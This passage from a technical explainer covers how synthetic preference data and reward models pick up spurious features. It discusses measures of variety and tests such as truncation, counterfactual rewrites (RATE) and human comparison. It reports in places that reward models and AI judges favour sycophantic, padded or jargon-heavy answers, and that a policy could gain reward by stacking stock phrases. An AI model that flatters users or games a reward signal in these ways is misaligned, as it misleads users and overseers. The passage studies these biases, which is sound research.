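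Another option is to find the real embeddings closest to each synthetic one and read their texts. This could show that a synthetic chosen response has moved in among rejected ones. But if the noise is small, the nearest text will usually be the original response, which reveals little about what changed.

A control experiment could test whether the VAE's separate final layers leave traces in the embeddings. The developer would assign the labels "chosen" and "rejected" at random, train the VAE, and generate synthetic pairs from responses not used in training. Because random labels contain no information about quality, a classifier trained on some of these pairs could distinguish chosen from rejected embeddings in the others only if the synthesis process had added a clue.

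The finished reward model is easier to examine than its training data, because it can score ordinary text once the language model has embedded it. A developer can give it two responses that differ in one feature and compare the scores. Reading the responses it selects can also reveal problems that an average hides. In one example from *Limited Preference Data?*, the reward model trained with LENS selected a summary of a housing question that ended with the stray words "Stuff to do." The gold model still scored this summary higher (−0.8) than the one selected by the reward model trained on the original pairs alone (−2.3).

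A later method, *Less is Enough* (2026), keeps part of the latent-space approach but produces readable pairs. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an embedding as a small number of active features from a large set. The method gives a language model a description of one feature with example passages, and asks for a question with a chosen and a rejected response of roughly similar length. A developer can check whether the lengths match, but the language model's style can enter the data again.

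## How does a lack of variety in synthetic pairs limit a reward model?

Latent-space synthesis can turn 1,000 preference pairs into 8,000 without adding a prompt or a judgement. Pairs written as text can have a milder form of the same problem, because a generator may keep producing similar prompts, answers and mistakes. A preference dataset can lack variety in four ways:

| What lacks variety | Example | What the reward model fails to learn |
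|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Every prompt asks how to do something | A numbered list can spoil an argument |
| Responses | Every metaphor about time compares it to a river | How to score any other metaphor |
| Differences between chosen and rejected | Every rejected answer has a wrong number | Leaving out a safety warning is also a fault |
| Preferences | One judge labels every pair | Many people would have chosen the other answer |

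The linear model explains the first three gaps. If both answers always include the safety warning, or both always omit it, training never changes the weight on the warning. When the prompts lack variety, the missing feature is a combination of prompt and answer, such as a list in reply to a question that calls for an argument.

A real reward model starts from a language model that already represents many related ideas, so if it learns to penalise wrong boiling times, it may also penalise wrong dates. Only a test on new kinds of pairs can show how far it generalises.

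### Prompts

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tested a small reward model on 25 pairs from each of six datasets. The model had trained on four of the datasets but not the other two. For each pair, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.734 on the four training datasets and 0.377 on the other two.

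The drop is large, but 50 pairs leave a wide margin of error (roughly 0.11 to 0.59 for the second figure). The new datasets may also differ from the old ones in their responses, so the prompts may not be the only cause of the drop.

An experiment in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) better isolates the effect of the prompts. The researchers had the same language model answer real users' prompts and synthetic ones, then trained policies on each set. When tested on other real prompts, the policies trained on real prompts earned higher rewards and won more comparisons. However, the experiment tested policies rather than reward models, and the advantage may come from the similarity between the training and test prompts rather than from greater variety.

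### Similar responses

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much language models repeat themselves and one another. They had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times, then compared the responses' embeddings. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests.

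Different models also produced similar text, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto when asked for one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." A developer who adds a second generator may therefore gain less variety than expected.

However, responses to the same request share a topic and often a length and tone, which makes them similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, estimated this effect using responses from the original study. When a language model sorted the responses by idea, pairs with different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% exceeded 0.8. When the responses were grouped by embeddings instead, the median was 0.72 and 32% exceeded 0.8. Among all same-request pairs in the original study, 61.2%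 exceeded 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

Neither study compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

Schaeffer and colleagues examined metaphors about time in 2,150 responses from 43 models and found a river in 90.2% of the responses. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and a river is an old and common human metaphor for it. If nearly every response uses a river, a reward model trained on pairs of these responses mostly learns which river metaphor is better. It then has little basis for scoring a policy's response that compares time to a thief.

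### The Vendi score

An average similarity does not say how many distinct items a dataset contains. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that estimates this number. It starts with n items and a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for wholly dissimilar ones. The similarities between all the items form an n × n matrix K, and the score is

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

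where λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, and 0 log 0 counts as 0. The similarity function must be positive semidefinite, which ensures that no eigenvalue is negative. The eigenvalues also sum to 1, so they act like the shares of different species in a population. The exponential of their entropy is then an effective number of species.

For two identical pairs that are wholly unlike each other, K/4 has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and two of zero. The entropy is log 2, so the score is 2. Other sets of four give different scores:

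| Four items | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
| All wholly dissimilar | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |
| Two unrelated ideas, each worded in two ways (similarity 0.7) | 0.425, 0.425, 0.075, 0.075 | 3.05 |
| Four ideas in answer to one prompt (similarity 0.7 throughout) | 0.775, 0.075, 0.075, 0.075 | 2.18 |

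In the last two rows, the set with two ideas scores higher than the set with four. Rewording raises the score if the embedding is sensitive to wording, while a shared topic lowers it. Noise can also raise the score. Random strings of letters would score highly if the similarity function treated them as unlike one another, so Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality. Adding noise to embeddings carries the same risk. In *Limited Preference Data?*, the largest amount of noise presumably spread the copies out more than a moderate amount did, but it gave a worse reward model.

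Schaeffer and colleagues found a gap between measured variety and the number of ideas in real text. When they asked 15 models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of the responses, a close relative of the Vendi score, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas, as labelled by a language model, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance. The most common idea became less dominant, and the labeller could not classify many of the new responses, so the true change in ideas is uncertain.

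In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, and how closely related the topics were. The Vendi score's average rank correlation with the true order was 0.77, compared with 0.88 for the best measure, Graph Entropy. An embedding designed to capture style could not measure variety in meaning, so a developer has to choose an embedding that suits the kind of variety being measured.

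If a developer measures variety in only the prompts or responses of a preference dataset, the score can be high because the answers cover many topics, even when the rejected answers all contain the same kind of error. The developer could instead subtract each rejected response's embedding from that of the chosen response and measure variety in the results. This would be closer to counting the ways chosen and rejected responses differ, although changes in wording would still affect the count.

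### A preference for typical text

Labels can also favour the most conventional response. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They tested for it in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs whose two responses had the same correctness rating and fitted

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x) + noise

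Here r_true is true usefulness, and π₀ is a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not had preference training. A positive α means that raters favour text to which the base model assigns high probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. Some of this preference may be justified, because the clearer of two equally correct answers may also be more typical.

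A reward model that fits these labels perfectly will reproduce the preference. If a developer then trains a policy from π₀ with the usual penalty β for drifting away, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the base model tells one 60% of the time and the other 40%. With γ = 2, the more common joke's share rises to 69%, and with γ = 5 it rises to 88%. The fitted values of α don't give γ directly, because the researchers used the average likelihood per token, while the formula uses the likelihood of the whole response.

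The measured bias comes from human ratings, and the loss of variety occurs in the policy. The two could reinforce each other in synthetic data if the narrower policy generates the responses used to train the next reward model. This isn't inevitable, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on example responses can be either less or more varied than their target, depending on the model and dataset.

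### Too few kinds of difference

The clearest experiments on the kinds of difference between paired examples predate today's reward models. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) studied classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People create counterfactual data by making small edits that change the correct label, such as replacing "eating" with "drinking". Training on these edits should teach a classifier which words matter, but the classifier may learn only about the kinds of words that people edited.

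Joshi and He trained classifiers on 700 ordinary examples and 700 edited versions, using one kind of edit at a time. They compared each with a classifier trained on the same number of ordinary examples:

| Training data | Accuracy on insertions | Accuracy on word replacements | Accuracy on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Edits that insert words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |

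Training on insertions improved performance on new insertions but reduced it elsewhere. When Joshi and He added more kinds of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples, accuracy on a different dataset rose. Adding examples alone did not have the same benefit. Beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary data gave better results than edited data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also found no advantage for edited data over similar amounts of ordinary data, and the gains it reported accompanied more varied word sequences.

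The edits also strengthened a spurious association between words such as "not" and contradictions. Sentences containing these words were already usually contradictions in the original data, and people often added such words to create new contradictions. On one set of counterexamples, accuracy was 49.6% after training on the edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data.

These results may only partly apply to preference pairs. In a classifier's training data, the unedited words appear with both labels, which pushes the classifier to give them less weight. In a preference pair, the shared text cancels out, so a linear reward model learns nothing about it. Narrow edits would then mainly leave the reward model untrained on the features they don't change. They could still reduce the weights on other core features indirectly, because a larger weight on the edited feature can explain labels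 that those features would otherwise have helped to explain.

The effect on spurious features probably does carry over. If the generator in the earlier example of 100 natural and 100 synthetic pairs can improve answers in k different ways, and each way leaves its own stock phrase in the chosen response, then each phrase distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one in 100/k of the synthetic pairs. In the natural pairs, the phrases vary independently and don't predict which response is chosen. The straight-line approximation then gives each phrase a weight of 2/(k + 1), which is 1.0 for one kind of improvement, 0.4 for four and 0.18 for ten.

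When synthetic pairs differ in only a few ways, each phrase predicts more labels and earns a larger weight. But more variety doesn't remove the total incentive to use these phrases. A policy that used all four at once would gain 1.6 points, compared with 1.0 for the single phrase. And if the generator left the same phrase in every response it improved, more kinds of improvement would not reduce that phrase's weight. A lack of variety can also make core and spurious features vary together, which allows leakage between them.

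No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have kept the number of preference pairs fixed, varied the kinds of difference between responses, and measured a reward model's accuracy on new distributions. The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) could help with the measurement. Each item has four responses in different styles and prompts that call for each style, so a reward model that always prefers one style will fail on prompts that call for the others.

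### Whose preferences the labels represent

Suppose 60% of users prefer brief answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. If the labels come from a representative group, the reward gap between a brief and a detailed answer that best fits them under the Bradley-Terry model is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the labels come from one judge that always prefers brevity, a larger gap always fits them better, and the reward model learns to treat a matter of taste as a clear difference in quality.

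Padmakumar and colleagues found that their reward model did worse on matters of taste. Its correlation with people's estimated preferences was 0.802 on prompts with a single correct answer and 0.572 on prompts with several. Correlations tend to be lower when preferences are close to even, because there is less variation to predict. But the average error in the predicted share of people was also larger on prompts with several correct answers (0.263, compared with 0.163), so reduced variation doesn't explain the whole difference.

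Jiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in six highly ranked reward models. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 comparisons for each of 500 pairs. The reward models agreed less with people when responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Reduced variation could again explain part of the drop in agreement.

As a partial remedy, Padmakumar and colleagues asked a language model to judge each training pair ten times. They turned the votes into a margin, m, which is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.6 for eight votes to two, and 0 for an even split. The training loss becomes

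loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

The margin requires a wider gap when the votes agree, so contested pairs end up with relatively narrow gaps. The correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on prompts with several correct answers and from 0.377 to 0.488 on the new datasets. The test set had only 150 pairs, so these gains are uncertain.

Calling one model ten times may also be a poor substitute for asking ten people. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts on which models should have chosen evenly among several options and found that more than 94% of calls gave the same option. Repeated votes may therefore reflect how strongly one model leans towards an answer and have little to do with how much people disagree.

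Even with more representative labels, a single reward model could not serve both groups of users. With a reward gap of 0.41, best-of-N would always choose a brief answer over an otherwise equal detailed one. Reinforcement learning can preserve some variety, depending on the penalty β. If the starting policy writes brief and detailed answers equally often, the trained policy would write brief ones 60% of the time with β = 1 and 98% with β = 0.1.

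One alternative is to keep the preferences separate. In May 2026, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analysed a generator that repeatedly trains on its own selected outputs. In each round, it produces several candidates. A reward function r₁ guides the selection with probability q, and another, r₂, guides it with probability 1 − q. The generator then learns to reproduce the selected outputs. With very many candidates, its distribution changes by

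new p(x) = p(x) · [q · exp(r₁(x))/Z₁ + (1 − q) · exp(r₂(x))/Z₂]

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂). With only one reward function, repeated selection concentrates the generator on that function's favourite outputs. With two, the generator can keep producing outputs that suit each.

The proof requires both rewards to be bounded and their near-best outputs to form separate groups that the generator can already produce. It also requires all other outputs to lose probability in every round and the generator to fit the selected data exactly. If one group's outputs score low enough under the other reward, each group then keeps a share close to the probability of using its reward.

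How close depends on how well separated the two groups are. Suppose each group's reward gives the other group's outputs at most 0.135 times as much weight as its own group's outputs. With q = 0.5, each group's long-run share is then between 42% and 58%. With q = 0.1, the lower limit for the minority is zero, so the theorem does not guarantee that it survives. In an experiment with images, outputs stayed varied when two preferences were used equally often, but a preference used 30% of the time almost disappeared.

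The theory concerns generators and takes the reward functions as given, so it does not show how to learn them from preference pairs. It also assumes that each round replaces the training data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) notes that adding synthetic data to the existing real data has been shown to be more stable.

### When less variety may be worth it

Selecting data for quality usually removes some variety, but the remaining pairs can still train a better reward model, as the Skywork project's small curated subset did. That project also had trouble with conflicting labels, which suggests that consistent labels help too, provided they reflect quality and not just one judge's habits.

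Using several models to write the responses has a similar drawback, because the reward model can learn to identify which model wrote each one. It may also bring little benefit. *More is Less* (2025) trained policies with DPO on 10,000 prompts, taking the responses from one model or from several, and scores on general benchmarks barely differed. However, these benchmarks mainly test knowledge and reasoning, and the study did not train new reward models on the different mixtures and test them on unfamiliar pairs.

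Narrow data can also be an efficient use of a small budget. In Joshi and He's experiments, edited examples gave better results than ordinary ones when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. A reward model for customer service may never need to judge poetry, so its developer could reasonably spend the whole budget on complaints about late parcels.

The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a compromise for a general reward model. The developers balance the prompts across the abilities they want to cover and sample responses from their best models. Before people label the responses, the developers filter them by edit distance and similarity of meaning, and balance their lengths. This can remove near-duplicates without adding responses from weaker models, but the responses will still share any habits common to the best models.

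## How can one test whether a reward model relies on a suspected feature?

A developer who suspects that the chosen responses share a feature, such as heavy use of jargon, can start by counting how often it appears in the training pairs. Only pairs in which one response has the feature and the other doesn't are useful, because a feature present in both cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss. In the 2,500 training pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues sampled, the response with jargon was the chosen one in 54.4% of such comparisons. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the pairs differed in jargon. With 400, the standard error would be 2.5 percentage points and the result could be chance, but with 1,600 it would be 1.25 points and chance would be a poor explanation.

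Recognising jargon requires more judgement than counting words, so Bharadwaj and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to identify it. Their count therefore depends on what GPT-4o classifies as jargon. In the same prompt, they had the model label the user's question as technical or not, which lets a developer count separately the cases where technical terms are appropriate.

A reward model could learn to use a feature with an uneven count, but it may not, and because of leakage it could also use one with an even count.

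### Hiding the prompt

A developer can also train a classifier on the two responses without the prompt. If it predicts the label well, something in the responses alone must reveal which one was preferred. In the egg question, nobody can choose between "ten minutes" and "three minutes" without knowing whether the user wants a firm or soft yolk, so a classifier that gets such pairs right without the prompt has probably found a trace of editing, such as the stray gas stove.

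But high accuracy can also reflect real differences in quality that are detectable without seeing the question. The apology for the late parcel is more courteous than the reply that these things happen, and courtesy is part of good service. A classifier can also recognise bad grammar or a false statement. The result is easier to interpret if the developer runs the same classifier on human-labelled pairs about similar topics and compares the two accuracies.

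A reward model that sees the prompt may not depend on a shortcut even when one exists. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested for this dependence in classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They took examples that a model could label correctly from one part of the input alone and edited the other part so that the correct label changed. Classifiers given the full input still used the edited context, even though their training data contained strong shortcuts.

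Low accuracy does not show that a dataset is free of spurious patterns either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes patterns that appear only when a model sees both parts of the input. In one set of sentence pairs, the word "camera" at the end of the first sentence and a crying child in the second usually meant a contradiction. A model that saw only the second sentence gave the wrong label, and adding "camera" from the first corrected it. A preference dataset could have a similar pattern if the chosen response tended to repeat the user's phrases. A classifier that did not see the prompt could not detect the repetition.

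The same idea works on a finished reward model. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the question from the input of reward models that estimate the probability that a math solution is correct. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 64.4% of problems on average across four benchmarks. The figure rose to 66.5% when a reward model chose the best of 16 solutions, and to 66.1% when the reward model did so without seeing the question.

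Xu and colleagues conclude that these reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent. That may be so, but a worked solution usually restates the quantities in the problem, so deleting the question may remove little information. In another of their tests, which supports this reading, replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores more than deleting the question did, especially on school mathematics. If the models ignored the question, changing its numbers could not have affected their scores. Contradicting the prompt is therefore a better test of whether a reward model uses it than deleting the prompt, which tests whether the model needs it.

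Changing the wording of a prompt can also change the scores. To account for this, *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scores each response under its own prompt, a generic instruction, several wrong prompts and three paraphrases of the original. The paraphrases show roughly how much scores move when the meaning stays the same. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, comparing rankings is also safer than comparing raw scores, since a new prompt can shift the scores of all responses together.

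### Cutting the responses short

Hiding the end of each response can show where in the text the label becomes predictable. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, kept only the first part of both responses in every training pair and trained reward models from gemma-2b-it, a small open model. They then measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
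|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Half of each response was about as useful as the whole, and more useful on the RLHFlow data. The pattern also appears in SHP, whose responses and preferences come from people, so it isn't limited to text written by language models. Even shorter pieces were clearly less useful. In a separate experiment on four UltraFeedback tasks, average accuracy was 88% with full responses and 70.5% with the first tenth of each.

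The overall scores were stable, but scores in some categories changed a lot. When Qi and colleagues trained on only the first 40% of each Skywork response, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. The omitted text evidently affected what the reward model learned, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

A signal early in a response may be either core or spurious. Qi and colleagues illustrate their finding with the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Each response gives its answer in the first sentence, so a reward model could judge correctness from that sentence alone. But a stock opening phrase would also appear there, so training on truncated text would preserve it too. A developer could distinguish the two by deleting the opening phrase and keeping the answer.

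Truncation by percentage also leaves a length signal intact. If one response is twice as long as the other, its first half is also twice as long as the other's first half. Cutting both responses to the same number of tokens would remove this signal if both had at least that many tokens.

### Changing one feature

None of these checks separates a feature from whatever tends to accompany it. Comparing a reward model's average scores for responses with and without the feature has the same weakness. If responses with jargon score two points higher, the reason could be that experts use more jargon and also give better answers. A counterfactual test changes the feature within a response and measures how much the score changes.

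The cleanest tests use exact edits, which a program can make by adding an opening phrase or removing bold type without changing anything else. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* applies this approach to a core feature by replacing only the final answer in a mathematical solution. Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one should lower the score, and the reverse should raise it. Testing both directions is important because either edit makes the answer disagree with the working above it, so a reward model that only penalised such disagreement would lower its score both times. The scores from CausalRM, the paper's corrected reward model, moved in the expected direction in both tests.

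Researchers can't change tone, jargon or vagueness with an exact edit, so they usually ask a language model to rewrite the response. The rewrite may also fix typos, drop a detail or change the layout, so a rise in the score may have nothing to do with the target feature.

Filters can remove some bad rewrites. *DynaCF* (2026), a training method that uses counterfactual edits, rejects a rewrite if it shares too few tokens with the original or, in fields such as mathematics, loses any of the original numbers. A rewrite that corrected a few spelling mistakes would probably still pass the overlap test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has two AI judges rate how well a rewrite changes the target feature while preserving everything else. One judge, GPT-5-mini, also wrote the rewrites, so it may miss unintended changes that it tends to make.

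### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, accept that rewrites are imperfect and try to make the imperfections cancel. They rewrite a response to change the feature, then rewrite the result to change it back. They compare these two rewrites with each other and leave out the original, so both texts carry traces of rewriting.

Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of response y that has the feature, and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. If y had the feature to begin with, its estimated effect on the score is

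r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0))

If y did not have the feature, the estimate is

r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Averaging these over all responses gives the overall effect. The average can also differ between the two groups, because removing jargon from expert answers may not have the same effect as adding it to plain ones.

To check the method, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should not matter at all: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typos only to the reviews that did. The reward model, FsfairX, gave these scores to two of the reviews and their rewrites:

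| Review | Original | First rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| With typos | Vowel, −7.6 | Consonant, −5.6 | Vowel, −5.6 |
| Without typos | Consonant, −5.2 | Vowel, −5.2 | Consonant, −5.1 |

Comparing the two originals suggests that a vowel lowers the score by 2.4 points. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for one review and −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 for the other, an average of −1.0. The rewriting model had corrected the typos without being asked, so this comparison counts the typos' effect on the score as part of the vowel's. RATE gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 and −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1, an average of −0.05.

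The first rewrite of the review without typos also changed "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend". The second rewrite kept the change, so both texts that RATE compares contain it, and it cannot affect the result much.

Across the full set of reviews, the RATE estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other two estimates became increasingly wrong. The researchers also tested a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, assuming that length should hardly affect it. The RATE estimate again stayed near zero when they made the positive reviews longer on average. Both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews cost about $60 with GPT-4o.

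The proof that the errors cancel requires two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the change, and their effect on the score must add to that of the target feature. Correcting typos probably satisfies the first assumption, because a model does it whichever way it is asked to change the target feature, but changing the length may not. A model asked for a longer answer about exercise may add jogging and cycling, then remove them when asked to shorten the result. The two rewrites then differ in content as well as length, and RATE attributes the whole difference in score to length.

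RATE found smaller effects of length in existing reward models than a comparison of average scores did. One model, from the company NCSOFT, was meant to correct several biases in FsfairX, including its preference for length. By RATE's estimates, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the newer model may have begun to penalise complexity. A developer who relied on average scores could therefore overcorrect a bias that was partly an artefact of the test data.

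### Comparing the reward model with people

A feature's effect on the score is a fault only if it is unwarranted. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore used RATE to make pairs and also asked people to judge them. They tested length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 queries for each feature and three human judgements for each pair. The four reward models were trained on the same Skywork data but started from different language models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

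Two measures summarise the results. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which its choice differs from that of the human majority. Suppose the feature is jargon and there are ten pairs:

| Pairs | Human majority prefers | Reward model prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Jargon | Jargon |
| 3 to 6 | Plain language | Jargon |
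| 7 | Jargon | Plain language |
| 8 to 10 | Plain language | Plain language |

The reward model chooses jargon in six of the ten pairs, so its skew is 60%. The human skew is 30%. The model and the humans disagree on pairs 3 to 7, so miscalibration is 50%. The skews differ by only 30 points because the model wrongly chooses jargon in four of those pairs and wrongly rejects it in pair 7, which offsets one of the four errors. A reward model could match the human skew and still choose jargon in the wrong pairs, so the study needs both measures.

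On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, and disagreed with the human majority on more than 50% of the jargon pairs. Disagreement would have been about 49% if the reward models had preferred jargon at the same rate but their choices had been unrelated to people's. Their choices therefore seem to have been no use for predicting when people would accept technical language.

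On structure, the reward models had an error of about 15% and chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. People chose it about as often, so the strong preference was not in itself a fault. However, two judges who independently chose the structured version 89.5% of the time would disagree on 19% of pairs, which is not much higher than the models' error. The reward models had learned how often people prefer structure, but the test had few pairs that could show whether they could predict when people prefer the other version.

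Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature between the two responses in these pairs with which response was chosen. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's, so the reward model tended to favour responses with more of these features, while people slightly disliked them.

The jargon results show why counting alone can mislead. In the training data, the response with jargon won slightly more than half of the comparisons. When the researchers isolated jargon, people rejected it in about four pairs out of five. Annotators may have chosen the training responses with jargon because they were also more detailed or more accurate. Isolating a feature also makes it more noticeable, which could exaggerate people's dislike of it.

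The human majority is a weaker standard for some features than for others. The study reports an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. For length the rate was 71.9%, so only about one pair in six had a unanimous vote. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous one time in four, although here they could also vote for a tie. Some of the apparent error on length may therefore be noise in the human votes. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but three of the researchers judged those pairs because the questions required specialist knowledge.

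The rewrites also didn't always change only the intended feature. To make an answer vaguer, the researchers asked for a broader one that covered more aspects of the topic, and to reverse this, they asked for more depth on one aspect. In their example, the vague version also reads as a series of points with headings, so a reward model could have chosen it for its structure.

The study applied the same test to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as AI judges. They preferred the more sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models were much closer to people on sycophancy. A developer who used such judges to label new pairs could therefore give a reward model a bias that it had not learned from its existing data.

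### Using questions with known answers

Fein and colleagues avoid the need for a human majority by using questions with a correct answer. Accuracy is then how often a reward model ranks the correct answer above a wrong one. They tested three models from the Skywork-V2 project, one from the research institute AllenAI, and an older model based on DeBERTa:

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, padded correct answer | Accuracy lost when correct answer is hedged | Agreement with user's wrong suggestion |
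|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

The first two columns give the results for the school mathematics problems, on which the older and newer models had opposite length biases. The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from wrong answers of ordinary length, yet it scored 83.7% when the correct answers were padded. A test in which correct answers were longer would have made it look competent. The other four models lost between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct answers were padded.

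This comparison has the weakness that RATE tries to remove. A language model rewrote the correct answers to make them longer, but the concise and wrong answers were ordinary samples. Some of the lost accuracy could come from mistakes or style changes in the rewrites. Shortening the padded answers again and scoring the result would show how much of the loss they caused.

In the uncertainty test, the researchers put a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer instead of rewriting it. They would accept a lower score for a hedged correct answer than for a direct one, as long as it still beat a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not. The hedge also makes the answer longer, so a confident opening with the same number of words would be a useful control.

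The models should also score a wrong answer higher if it expresses doubt than if it doesn't. Skywork-Llama-8B did so for only 0.7% of the mathematics questions. The effect depended on the subject as well as the model. On a set of general-knowledge questions, AllenAI's model scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues changed the user's message and left the possible answers alone. They kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models favoured the suggestion between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time; ideally, they never would. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models treat sycophancy much as people do, but they tested an agreeable tone rather than agreement with a factual error, so a reward model could pass one test and fail the other.

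### Sensitivity to a model's style

A writing style is harder to add or remove than a hedge, so Fein and colleagues measured it with probabilities. For a response y and a language model m, they calculated

s_m = log P_m(y | x) / number of bytes in y

This is higher when the response is more predictable to m. They then subtracted the median value for nine other language models. The result is positive if the response is more typical of m than of the others. The subtraction helps separate m's style from text that is predictable to every model.

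The researchers compared this measure with reward scores for 4,800 responses from 24 language models. The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model. For individual language models, the correlation was sometimes as strong as 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. Squaring these values suggests that one model's style could account for 4% to 16% of the variation in reward rankings, compared with about 1% on average. But the comparison didn't use counterfactual pairs, and a positive correlation could arise because a model with a recognisable style also writes better answers.

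*RewardBench 2* (2025), a successor to RewardBench, reduces this problem by comparing how different reward models score the same responses. If one reward model scores a certain language model's text higher than the others do, quality can't fully explain the difference. Reward models slightly favoured text from the language model they had started from. Those trained on preference data containing responses from Tulu, an open family of models, also favoured Tulu's text, but the preference for the starting model remained after the researchers separated the results by training data. A reward model's preference for a generator's style may therefore predate its training on synthetic pairs. A developer could test this by training a second reward model on the same pairs, but with an unrelated starting model, and checking whether the preference persists.

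## How can one find spurious features that nobody suspected?

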